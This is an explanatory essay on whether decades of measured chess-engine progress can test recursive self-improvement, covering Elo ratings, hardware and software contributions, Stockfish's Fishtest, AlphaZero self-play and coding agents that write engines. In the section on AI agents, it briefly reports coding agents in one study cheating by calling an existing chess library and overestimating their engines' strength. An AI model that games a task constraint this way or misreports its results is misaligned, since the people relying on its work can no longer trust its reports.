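# Why smooth computer chess progress cannot test recursive self-improvement feedback loops

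## What claim is computer chess supposed to test?

Computer chess, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with chess-playing programs, has one of the field's longest records of measured progress. Over about half a century, programs climbed from beginner's strength to a level no human can match, and they are still improving. People who think about the future of AI have read that record as evidence about whether AI in general, once it reaches roughly human level, will keep improving at a familiar pace or abruptly pull far ahead of humans.

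The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the machine's ability to design machines, because a machine that outdid everyone at poetry and tax law but lacked that ability would not start an explosion.

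The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. It is a feedback loop, a causal path by which a gain in a system's capability increases the research effort that produces the next gain. The version that gets the most attention today is narrower than Good's. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software loop in which AI takes over the research and engineering at AI companies and improves the algorithms used to build better AI.

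*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that whether self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion depends on the return on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, whereas Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The paper explains this return through the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In Chicago in December 1942 it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Self-improving AI could likewise fizzle out if each round of improvement yields less than the last, grow at roughly the pace of the ordinary economy, or run away.

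A runaway, or fast takeoff, is a move from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it in a short time. Authors differ on how short, and Yudkowsky allowed for anything from seconds to years. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of responding machine-learning researchers gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

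An input to progress is exogenous if it comes from outside the process and does not depend on how far the process has got, and endogenous if the process itself increases or decreases it. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers produce this doubling, so faster engineers should speed it up, even though a graph makes it look like a function of time. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, their speed would become endogenous. Yudkowsky wanted chess programs treated the same way, with their improvement described as a function of computing resources and the accumulated hours that human engineers spend on the algorithms.

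### The chess record

Chess has a yardstick that most fields lack. The Elo rating, which takes its name from its inventor, Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. As Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The prediction takes the form of an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player with a lead of D points it is

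expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, gives the example of a 200-point rating lead. The stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 76 points, some of them from draws. With a 100-point lead, the total would be about 64.

The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A program rated 3,200 should beat one rated 3,000 by the same margin as a 1,200 player beats a 1,000 player. A straight line on an Elo graph therefore means that each generation beats the previous one by the same margin, but not that each adds the same amount of chess knowledge or takes the same resources to produce. Berg checked the formula against nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2,900 and found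 it a fair approximation, though strong favourites playing white did somewhat better than it predicts.

The best-known series of engine ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose members played programs against one another in thousands of games on standard hardware. *Historic trends in chess AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, uses the rating of the top program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. That rating rose from 1,631 to 3,502, an average of 55 points a year. At that rate, a typical year's top program would score about 58% against the previous year's.

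AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain since the last data point by the average past rate to get the number of years the gain would have taken at that rate. It then subtracts the years that actually passed.

By that measure the chess series has no jump of more than ten years. The largest came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238. At the previous average of about 57 points a year, that 303-point gain equals a little over five years of progress. It took one year, so the jump was about four years. It was also partly an artefact, because the testers moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained about 120 points then.

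Progress looks regular only over decades, though. The leading engine at the end of 2013 was rated 3,241, three points above the leader of 2008. A smooth curve of chess progress averages over a sharp step and a five-year plateau.

A second exercise, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), put the time from beginner to superhuman play at about 49 years. The count starts in 1957 with a program rated around 800 and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list while the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. The start date is uncertain because it rests on a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date is also debatable because IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, though winning one match does not establish a higher rating. If either date moved by a decade, the crossing would still have taken a generation or more.

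Chess engines kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. Stefan Pohl, who runs long test matches between versions of the engine Stockfish, rated the September 2026 release 94 points above the June 2023 release, and development builds had gained another 15 points by late November. Pohl's scale does not convert to the Swedish one or to human ratings.

### Jumps and acceleration

People use "smooth progress" to mean either that progress comes without sudden jumps or that it does not speed up when its products contribute to further research. AI Impacts' figures are evidence about jumps, while the argument about fast takeoff is mostly about acceleration.

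The AI Impacts page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person) says that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, the explosion would look much like a discontinuity to anyone living through it.

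A feedback loop can speed up progress greatly without producing a large jump. If a field advances 10% faster each year because its products contribute to its research, then after 34 years, the length of the Swedish series, it is advancing about 25 times as fast as it did at the start. An analyst who compares each year's gain with the average of all earlier years would find that the largest jump is about two and a half years, which is smaller than the 2008 bump in chess. An analyst who fitted an exponential to the curve would find even smaller jumps. A search for jumps of more than ten years would therefore find none in this field, despite its feedback loop.

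Progress can also jump without a feedback loop. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate, though no bomb ever helped to design another. It found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it studied. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is weak evidence about technology in general, but it does make chess one of the smoother cases in the collection.

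AI Impacts makes this distinction on its wiki, where it files its work on both historical continuity and the human range under the heading "pace of AI progress without feedback".

### The inference from chess, and the objection

The chess record can still be used to argue against fast takeoff, and the argument is better than a vague appeal to smooth curves. The Swedish series shows no large jump and no lasting acceleration. The founders of the field chose chess because they hoped it would lead to more significant problems, and it is one of the few tasks on which machines have crossed the entire human range under careful measurement. If something about reaching human level made progress take off, it should have appeared around 2006. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, and by 50 points a year in the twelve years after that. Passing the best human player made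 no visible difference, except perhaps a slight slowing. Someone who has to forecast AI as a whole, and who distrusts arguments about machines that nobody has built yet, could reasonably start from a case like this one and ask for strong reasons to depart from it. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate events.

The objection is that being good at chess did nothing to speed up research on chess engines. The gains came from faster computers and human programmers, and would have arrived on much the same schedule whether the best engine of the day played like a club amateur or a world champion. If an AI system could do AI research, the research effort would depend on how capable the system was, which was never the case in computer chess. Believers in fast takeoff and sceptics should therefore both have predicted steady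 progress in chess.

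## What made chess engines stronger?

Whether that objection holds depends on where the gains came from, and we have enough measurements to check each input separately. For each, it matters who supplied it, why, and whether they would have supplied as much if engines had stayed weak.

### Faster computers

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. A ply is one move by one side. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simplified example in which each side always has ten moves to choose from. Looking four plies ahead then means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. Real programs avoid much of this work, but each extra ply still multiplies what remains. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*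 (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that an engine has to run about six times faster to search one ply deeper.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson, the computer scientist who built the chess machine Belle, measured how much each extra ply of search raised its rating by playing versions of Belle that differed only in search depth against each other. Between ratings of about 1,400 and 2,000, each extra ply added around 200 points. Above 2,000, and beyond seven plies, it added less. Searching one ply deeper takes about a sixfold speed-up, or 2.6 doublings, so between 1,400 and 2,000 Belle gained about 77 points each time its speed doubled. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) uses the Belle result to explain why the long-run graph of engine ratings is so straight. Computers sped up exponentially, but the number of positions also grows exponentially with depth. The two roughly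 cancel, so engines gained plies, and with them rating points, at a regular pace.

Later tests covered a much wider range. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) played Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the leading open-source engine, against a copy with half as much time. Hippke then halved both budgets and repeated the match, for twelve halvings in all. A similar experiment used Houdini 3, an engine from 2013. The table shows how many rating points doubling the search added at four budgets.

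| Positions searched per move (approx.) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 260,000 to 520,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 28 |

For Houdini, the gain per doubling shrinks from over 200 points at small budgets to about 80 at large ones. Stockfish's gain shrinks faster, and Hippke's last doubling, to 17.5 million positions, added only 14 points. The Stockfish results are noisy because some matches were only 100 games long, and games between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate rating differences. Even so, the gain per doubling falls for both engines.

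Thompson and colleagues compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ratings rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of computing power. The increase was about 73 points per doubling, or 242 for a tenfold increase. If each doubling helps a given engine less than the one before, steady doubling alone should have produced shrinking gains. The gains probably held up because programmers kept rewriting engines to suit the larger machines. A 1980s program on a modern computer would gain little from another doubling, whereas a modern program was written with that computer in mind.

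Thompson and colleagues report that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in ratings. That figure includes much of the gain from software written to make use of faster machines, because programmers learned a great deal over the same six decades, and a regression on computing power alone also picks up the effects of anything else that rose at a similar pace. Their claim that computing power causes better play rests on engineers' own experiments rather than on the regression. They mention chess after 1997 as a possible exception, because the computers in use became cheaper and developers had less reason to prove that each increase was worthwhile.

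Most of this computing power came from companies with no particular interest in chess. The program that led the Swedish list in 1984 ran on a 4 MHz 6502, a cheap processor also used in the Apple II home computer. The leaders of 2005 and 2020 ran on ordinary AMD desktop chips. Manufacturers improved these chips for customers who wanted spreadsheets and video games, and would have released them on the same dates even if every chess engine had remained at club strength. This input was therefore exogenous by the definition given earlier.

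### Deep Blue's chips

IBM's Deep Blue is the main exception, because its engineers designed hardware specifically for chess. The final machine had 480 specialised processors. The project grew out of student work at Carnegie Mellon University, and IBM hired the builders in 1989. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists speeds for this line of machines of 50,000 positions a second in 1985, 2 million in 1989 and 200 million in 1997, which is a doubling roughly every year. When planning the hardware needed to beat Kasparov, the team assumed that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. By that rule, the 4,000-fold increase between 1985 and 1997 would have added about 720 points.

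In this case the machine's strength did affect the supply of hardware. IBM probably would not have paid for years of chip design if the earlier machines had been losing to club players. But the better machines helped the project by impressing IBM's management, not by designing chips. A machine rated 300 points higher did not help its engineers lay out the next circuit.

### Better programs

Programmers improved engines through pruning, evaluation and tuning. Pruning means skipping lines that cannot change the decision. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. In the simplified tree with ten moves per ply, this can reduce the million positions at six plies to about 2,000 if the program examines the best moves first. A better evaluation gives a more accurate score to the positions where the search stops. Tuning adjusts the numbers inside the program,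 such as the value of a bishop or how soon to stop searching an unpromising line. Experts wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand from chess concepts until 2020, when a neural network began to replace it.

Software and hardware improved together, but their effects can be separated by running an engine on another era's hardware. Hippke's series of halvings simulates old computers, since a slower machine searches fewer positions in the same time. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997. Home-computer engines of the time did not reach that level until about 2006. Roughly ten years of programming, from 2006 to 2016, therefore made up for roughly ten years of chip improvements. The estimate is uncertain by several years, and Hippke's first attempt gave 1994 rather than 1997.

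Enthusiasts have run less formal versions of the same test. The blog post *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025) describes a modern Stockfish on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, decisively beating the version of Fritz that drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, Rom77 (2025) quotes the results of a blogger who estimated that current Stockfish would drop to the level of top humans only at around 100 positions a second. Deep Blue needed 200 million. That is a difference of a factor of two million, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because Stockfish does much more work on each position.

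In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tests a claim he had heard from two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, that ten years of apparent progress in chess engines was entirely due to hardware. In September 2014, he ran the latest version of Komodo on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. On equal hardware, a ratings list put Komodo 8 at 3,232 and Shredder 9, the oldest comparable version on the list, at 2,725. Six games is a small sample, and Silver wrote for a company that sold Komodo, but if the players had been right, the phone should have lost heavily. In a more extreme case from Rom77's thread, Fruit 2.1, a strong engine of 2005, had a thousand times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish and still lost badly.

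The reverse experiment runs an old engine on new hardware. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) matched a current Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, on the same modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which proves that it was weaker but gives no usable estimate of how much weaker. To get an estimate, Hippke compared engines closer in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to play level with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years a good home computer became only about eight times faster, and giving Stockfish 3 that advantage closed 189 points of the gap.

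The full gap was 379 points on an independent ratings list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions. Hardware therefore accounts for between 30% and 50% of the progress, and software for the rest. The split is similar when measured in doublings of computing power, with software gains equivalent to five doublings over the period and hardware supplying three. Hippke's games were all very fast, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

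Grace had reached a similar result in 2013 by comparing ratings lists, attributing about half of the improvement over four decades to hardware, but called the estimates "very noisy". Older literature claimed that each ply gained through faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 had raised the best programs by 200 points. That would mean software contributed almost nothing in that decade. Grace thought this implausible, because versions of the engine Rybka differed by about 200 points on the same hardware.

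No single division of chess engine progress between software and hardware is right for every purpose. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, named better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers as three sources of progress. A test on a modern machine counts the third source as software progress, because it favours the modern engine, which was written for such machines. Much of that advantage disappears on an old machine. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure the advantage on both old and modern machines.

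Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, made the same point in Rom77's thread, arguing that most recent software progress was possible only because computers had gained speed and memory. Others in the thread wanted to see a modern engine beat the best programs of the early 1990s using only the 64 kilobytes of program memory that those programs had. The engine ice4 partly meets that challenge, since its whole program fits into 4,096 bytes and it has a rating of 3,151, although it earned that rating on modern hardware.

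Hardware and software probably contributed about equally for most of the record, with software contributing more in the last decade or so. According to the Stockfish 17 release notes, that version can produce analysis of roughly the same quality at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 on the same computer. A more exact split would not affect the argument about feedback, because human programmers wrote the better programs and the chip industry built the faster machines.

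### The people who tested them

For decades, those programmers worked alone or in small groups, some at universities and some for companies that sold chess software. Their way of working changed in 2013, when Marco Costalba announced the third version of Stockfish and a new testing system written by Gary Linscott. Costalba explained in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework* that the system was meant to spread test games over many computers so that developers could try more changes and get results sooner.

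A developer submits a change to the code, called a patch. According to Fishtest's documentation, volunteers' computers download the current Stockfish, the patched version and a book of openings, and play the two versions against each other in the background. Each computer first measures its own speed and adjusts the time limits, so that an old laptop and a new server produce comparable games. The computers send the results to a central server, which determines whether the patch has passed.

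The difficulty is that most patches make almost no difference. If a patch is worth two rating points, the patched version should score 50.3% against the old one, and it takes tens of thousands of games to tell that from luck. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a sequential test, which examines the results as they arrive instead of waiting for a fixed number of games. In its basic form, such a test compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch gains two points and that it gains nothing:

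likelihood ratio = P(results if the patch gains two points) / P(results if it gains nothing)

The server accepts the patch if this ratio rises above an upper limit and rejects it if the ratio falls below a lower one. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Clearly good and clearly bad patches reach a limit early, which leaves more computer time for the borderline ones.

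For Stockfish 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Together these added 36 points, an average of less than a fifth of a point each. To find them, volunteers' computers played about a billion games in a year, or about 75,000 for each change tested. The testing system could later use tens of thousands of processor cores at once, and in the notes for version 17.1 the team called reliable access to testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". The test counts are public, and the research group Epoch AI has used them as a measure of research effort in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

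A stronger Stockfish does not speed up its own development, because people think of the patches and the clock limits how long a test game lasts, however well the engine plays. The two most recent releases made similar gains over their predecessors, up to 46 Elo points for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19. Stockfish had by then been far stronger than any human player for years, yet the announcement of version 19 still asked readers to donate computer time.

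Faster hardware does speed up research on chess engines. One contributor to *The future of computer chess* guessed that a modern computer could test changes to an early 1990s engine about a thousand times faster than its author could then. Faster hardware therefore raised ratings both by letting engines search deeper and by letting programmers test more ideas. In experiments that run engines from one era on hardware from another, the second effect counts as software progress. So hardware mattered more than those experiments suggest, but it was still an outside input, because the extra speed came from the chip industry.

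### Ways in which stronger play did help

Playing strength had some influence on research effort, most obviously through money. Fidelity Electronics released the first consumer chess computer in 1977, and for the next few decades programmers could earn income from sales, which presumably depended in part on how well the product played. But strength and sales were only weakly linked. In the early 1990s the manufacturer Mephisto sold a chess computer named after Nigel Short, Kasparov's challenger for the world title. It was barely stronger than an existing model, rated 19 points higher on one list. It sold quite well in Britain at first, but within a year of Kasparov's easy win over Short its price had fallen from £269 to £199. Short's fame and defeat seem to have affected sales more than the machine's strength did.

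Publicity brought in the most money at one time through IBM, which ended the Deep Blue project after the computer beat Kasparov in 1997, having achieved what it wanted. In a feedback loop, that win would have increased later effort, but here it led the field's largest sponsor to leave. Thompson and colleagues note that the cost of the computers used for chess has fallen since 1997.

Programmers also learned from their engines' games. In an interview quoted by Grace, Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, said that supporters around the world sent him ideas for improving it, often positions it had played badly, and that some had donated hardware for testing. By the early 2000s engines were good enough for serious players to use as sparring partners, which must have increased the number of people who cared about them. But the positions were useful because they exposed mistakes, and weak engines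 also make plenty of mistakes. Houdart gained more from the published source code of two other engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. One programmer's good idea helped the next programmer, as in most of science, and programmers could have read the idea in the code just as easily if the engine had never played a game. Grace looked for a burst of progress from this sharing but, as of 2013, had not found one in the ratings.

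Volunteers are the hardest case to judge, because people probably prefer to give their time and electricity to the strongest engine. But when Fishtest was new, lucasart hoped in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that its openness would attract more talented people, a reason unrelated to how well Stockfish played. And much of the help Stockfish gained by being the best may otherwise have gone to rival projects, in which case it would add little to the field's total effort.

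The board game Go gives a rough idea of what would have happened if chess engines had stayed weak. Go programs were far below professional standard until 2015, but individuals, pairs of friends and university groups still worked on them. Grace found that the programs improved by about one stone (a step on Go's handicap scale) a year for three decades. Go has a different community, and its programmers could hope to be the first to beat a professional. Still, their decades of steady work on programs that lost to good amateurs suggest that chess programmers would not have needed a superhuman engine to keep going.

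These feedback paths all worked by changing how many people cared about engines and how much they were willing to spend. None of them involved an engine's better chess making each hour of programming more productive. The closest thing to an exception is the recent use of engines to score the positions that other engines' neural networks learn from.

Chess engines became stronger mainly because the chip industry made computers faster and programmers wrote better software. Faster computers let engines search deeper and also helped programmers test patches. Higher ratings had a weak effect on programmers' work through sales, publicity and volunteers, and the effect through IBM ended in 1997. Higher ratings did not speed up the chip industry, or the rate at which a programmer could think of an improvement and a computer could test it.

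## Did self-play make chess engines improve themselves?

Programmers supplied the chess knowledge in the engines described so far. Since 2017, some of the strongest engines have learned from games they played against themselves, so the claim that better play doesn't help produce the next engine looks wrong for them. This is probably the best objection to the premise that computer chess had no feedback loop.

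### AlphaZero's training cycle

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, began with the rules of chess and a neural network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) were random. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network has two outputs for any position. One is a probability p for each possible move, in effect a guess about which moves deserve attention. The other is a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeated four steps:

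1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position. It prefers moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet explored much. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
2. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move at random in proportion to π and carries on until the game ends, when the rules of chess determine the result, z.
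3. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that, for positions from these games, v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
4. The program uses the adjusted weights in its next games.

The third step minimises a quantity known as the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast was wrong. The second, a sum over moves, is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third penalises very large weights θ, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty.

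The cycle can raise the network's level because the search plays better than the network does alone. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a hobbyist's white paper, measured the difference for a much smaller network. Without search, the network rated 2,448 on the paper's internal scale, and 800 simulations per move raised that to 2,734. A search may find, for example, that a promising capture loses the queen two moves later. Training then makes the network rate such captures lower before searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. Game results can also correct mistakes that the network and the search share, because the results come from the rules of chess rather than from the network.

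AlphaZero's full training run took about nine hours and 44 million games, which were played using 5,000 of Google's first-generation neural-network chips, called TPUs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that 16 second-generation TPUs were used to adjust the weights. AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours. In a later match of 1,000 games, at three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, the fully trained program won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

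By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. In an earlier 100-game match at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play in an afternoon, but its final lead over the 2016 champion was equal to only about one or two years of progress at the Swedish list's average pace. The comparison is loose, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware and frequent draws compress the rating scale at this level. Still, the steep curve within one training run is weak evidence of how fast the best engines were improving.

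### Engines that train other engines

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but others copied its method. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, Gary Linscott, who had already written Fishtest, started an open-source project to build a similar engine, Leela. Volunteers' computers play Leela's training games.

The neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 is much smaller and works within the engine's existing search. Programmers call this kind of network NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again. This lets an ordinary processor evaluate positions very quickly. According to the archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, Stockfish at first used the network only when material was fairly balanced and kept the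 handwritten evaluation for other positions.

The network learns from a large collection of positions that engines have scored. In the simplest arrangement, Stockfish plays against itself while a program stores the positions and their search scores. The network then learns to estimate, without searching, the score that the search reached by examining many positions. AlphaZero's second output learns on the same principle, but from the result of the game. Here the search score replaces that result or is added to it.

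Leela soon became the more important source of Stockfish's training data. By June 2021, Stockfish's default NNUE network had been trained on Leela's data, according to *The importance of open data* (2021). In the forum thread *NNUE training set generation*, the programmer Connor McMonigle wrote that Leela had scored most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network. The training for Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong Leela network.

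Here one engine's strength contributes to another's. If Leela scores positions more accurately, Stockfish's network has better data to learn from. But a stronger teacher engine can also produce a weaker network. In *Games for Training NNUE?*, the engine programmer Andrew Grant reported that the best networks came from games in which the teacher had searched 40,000 positions per move. Doubling that to 80,000 should have made the teacher stronger, but the resulting networks were weaker. Grant suspected that the data had become too accurate for the network to learn from, though this is one programmer's experience with one engine.

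### Better weights, same method

Self-play improved AlphaZero's training data and, through the data, its weights. People chose the rest, including the layout of the network, the formula for the loss and the 800 simulations per move. They also set the learning rate, which determines how far each step changes the weights, and cut it three times during training, from 0.2 to 0.0002. DeepMind decided how many chips to use, and AlphaZero did not get more of them by playing better.

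Researchers changed the method between one program and the next. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, adopted a new network only if it beat the previous best by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero's designers dropped this test and updated a single network continuously. According to the journal article, four people designed the algorithm, with advice from seven others.

DeepMind also applied AlphaZero to Go and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) finds it surprising that one architecture could handle all three games. That generality came from the method the researchers wrote, and they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The finished chess network played no part in the 13 days of training for Go. DeepMind did not test whether it could have helped with that training, but it is hard to see how it could have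 helped design a learning algorithm. A chess network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result. Nobody can use it to find out whether a different loss formula would work better, however well it plays.

Stockfish's development log has many examples of work that people still do. In February 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026), a contributor removed one group of inputs from the network and saved 13 megabytes. In August, another contributor's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, shortened training, and *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) says the time saved will help with future experiments. This sped up chess research, but it came from knowledge about training neural networks, which Stockfish does not have. People also make the mistakes. According to *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), the developers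 who trained the June 2021 network on Leela's data forgot to include an adjustment they had planned.

Greater strength does not make new networks easier to test and may make them harder to test, because strong engines draw more often and a draw gives little information about which version is better.

A fixed method also runs out of gains. The improvement from one round of self-play is roughly

gain ≈ k × (strength with search − strength without search)

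where k is the share of that gap which the network manages to learn. Early on, the network makes crude mistakes that even a short search exposes, so the gap is wide and the lessons are simple. Later, the remaining mistakes need more than 800 simulations to find, or depend on distinctions too fine for a network of that size to store. More games between equal opponents end in draws, so the results teach less as well. Each round then adds less than the one before, until somebody supplies a larger network, a longer search or a better algorithm.

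AlphaZero's training run fits this description. AlphaZero went from random play to Stockfish's level in the first 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. After the remaining 400,000, it was about 52 Elo points ahead of Stockfish in the long match. The two measurements used different time limits, but that difference is far too small to explain the slowdown.

Self-play levels off much sooner with less computing power. Alsakka tried it on two desktop computers, and the network stalled between about 1,950 and 2,030 points. The same network had reached about 2,150 when it learned from Stockfish's scores, so it was large enough to play better. The search was too weak, and the games too few, to provide targets much better than the network's own guesses. Alsakka then made random changes to the weights and kept the versions that won. The new version seemed to be 47 points stronger, but it was 24 to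 41 points weaker in a 400-game rematch. Alsakka expects self-play to get past this plateau at a larger scale, since AlphaZero used about a thousand times as many games. If so, the level at which self-play stalls depends on how much computing power people provide.

### AI agents that write chess engines

Since 2025, programmers have also used general-purpose language models to write and improve chess engines. This resembles recursive self-improvement more closely than self-play does, because the language model changes the engine's code and can also change its training method.

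Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including one in Brainfuck, a language with eight commands. The best engine reached about 2,100 points, though in a few cases the agents cheated by calling an existing chess library. The agents tested their engines by playing games, but they overestimated playing strength by 200 to 1,100 points, mainly because they played too few games and played too fast. They used the same estimates to decide whether a change had helped, so they tended to stop too early.

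Other projects have produced much stronger engines. In *Sable 1.6* (2026), Dylan presented an engine whose code Claude wrote under Dylan's direction. Its neural evaluation learned from the engine's own games. Dylan rated the engine at about 3,200 on the scale of CCRL, a well-known engine rating list, and soon announced a stronger successor.

The largest documented gain came from Crafty, a competitive engine of 1996. For *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov in 1996?*, Carlini (2026) had language models add modern search and evaluation techniques to it. On a 200 MHz Pentium Pro from the same period, at one second a move, Crafty's rating rose from 1,999 to 2,718. The gain was large because the models could draw on thirty years of other people's discoveries. The models also rewrote Stockfish to run on that machine. A plain port rated 2,496, and adapting it to the old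 processor added another 350 points. This second gain is relevant to the question Christiano had offered money to answer, because it shows how much of a modern engine's strength can depend on fitting the program to the computer.

Improving the best engine is harder, since nobody has yet written down the ideas it lacks. In a 2025 forum discussion with Matovic, *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?*, the programmer Jost Triller described using a language model to generate patches for Stockfish. Of roughly 500 candidates, three passed Fishtest's short test. About two weeks later, a patch passed the long test as well, with 82,891 wins and 81,995 losses in 321,012 games, a gain of about one rating point. For Stockfish 15, by comparison, the team kept about one change in 65. Triller remarked that people also work by trial and error, but succeed more often. Language models have improved a great deal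 since then, so repeating the experiment could give better results.

Coding agents can also build the self-play loop. In *A claude code experiment, EXchess reborn as "Leaf"*, Homan used Claude Code to give an old engine a neural evaluation that learns from its games. After 50,000 games, it was still 300 to 350 points weaker than the handwritten one. Clauday's *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours* summarises a test in which agents had three hours to write an AlphaZero-style training program for Connect Four, a simpler game that the first player can always win with perfect play. Claude Opus 4.7's program, moving first, beat a perfect opponent in seven of eight trials. The agents were following a published method, but writing the training program is a researcher's work, which no chess network can do.

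These systems are useful because they can program, and that ability did not come from chess engines. A system can be good at one skill and bad at the other. In the discussion where Triller described the Stockfish patches, another participant had asked OpenAI's o3 model to analyse a chess position. The model gave an interesting but "totally wrong" explanation of why one side would win easily. Stockfish would analyse the position correctly, but it cannot write code. A better language model may lead to a better Stockfish, but that does not in turn improve the model's programming.

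Coding agents, like faster chips, are an external input to computer chess. If agents begin to find hundreds of good patches a month, engine ratings may climb faster, but the cause will still lie outside chess.

### How much to concede

Before AlphaZero, self-play had little effect on the top of the rating lists. Programs had learned this way for years. Silver and colleagues describe one, Meep, which started from random weights and then beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. But the strongest engines still relied on evaluations that people had designed. The Swedish series, which is the record people usually cite, ends before Stockfish adopted a neural network, so the claim that there was no feedback loop holds almost without qualification for that record.

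Since 2020, playing strength has contributed to later progress because stronger engines have provided better training data. They may also have saved some research effort, since experts no longer have to write evaluation rules by hand. But that saving came mostly from the switch to learned evaluations, and it does not grow with each new release. A Leela network that is 50 Elo points stronger can score the same positions more accurately, but designing the next network still takes people as much work as before.

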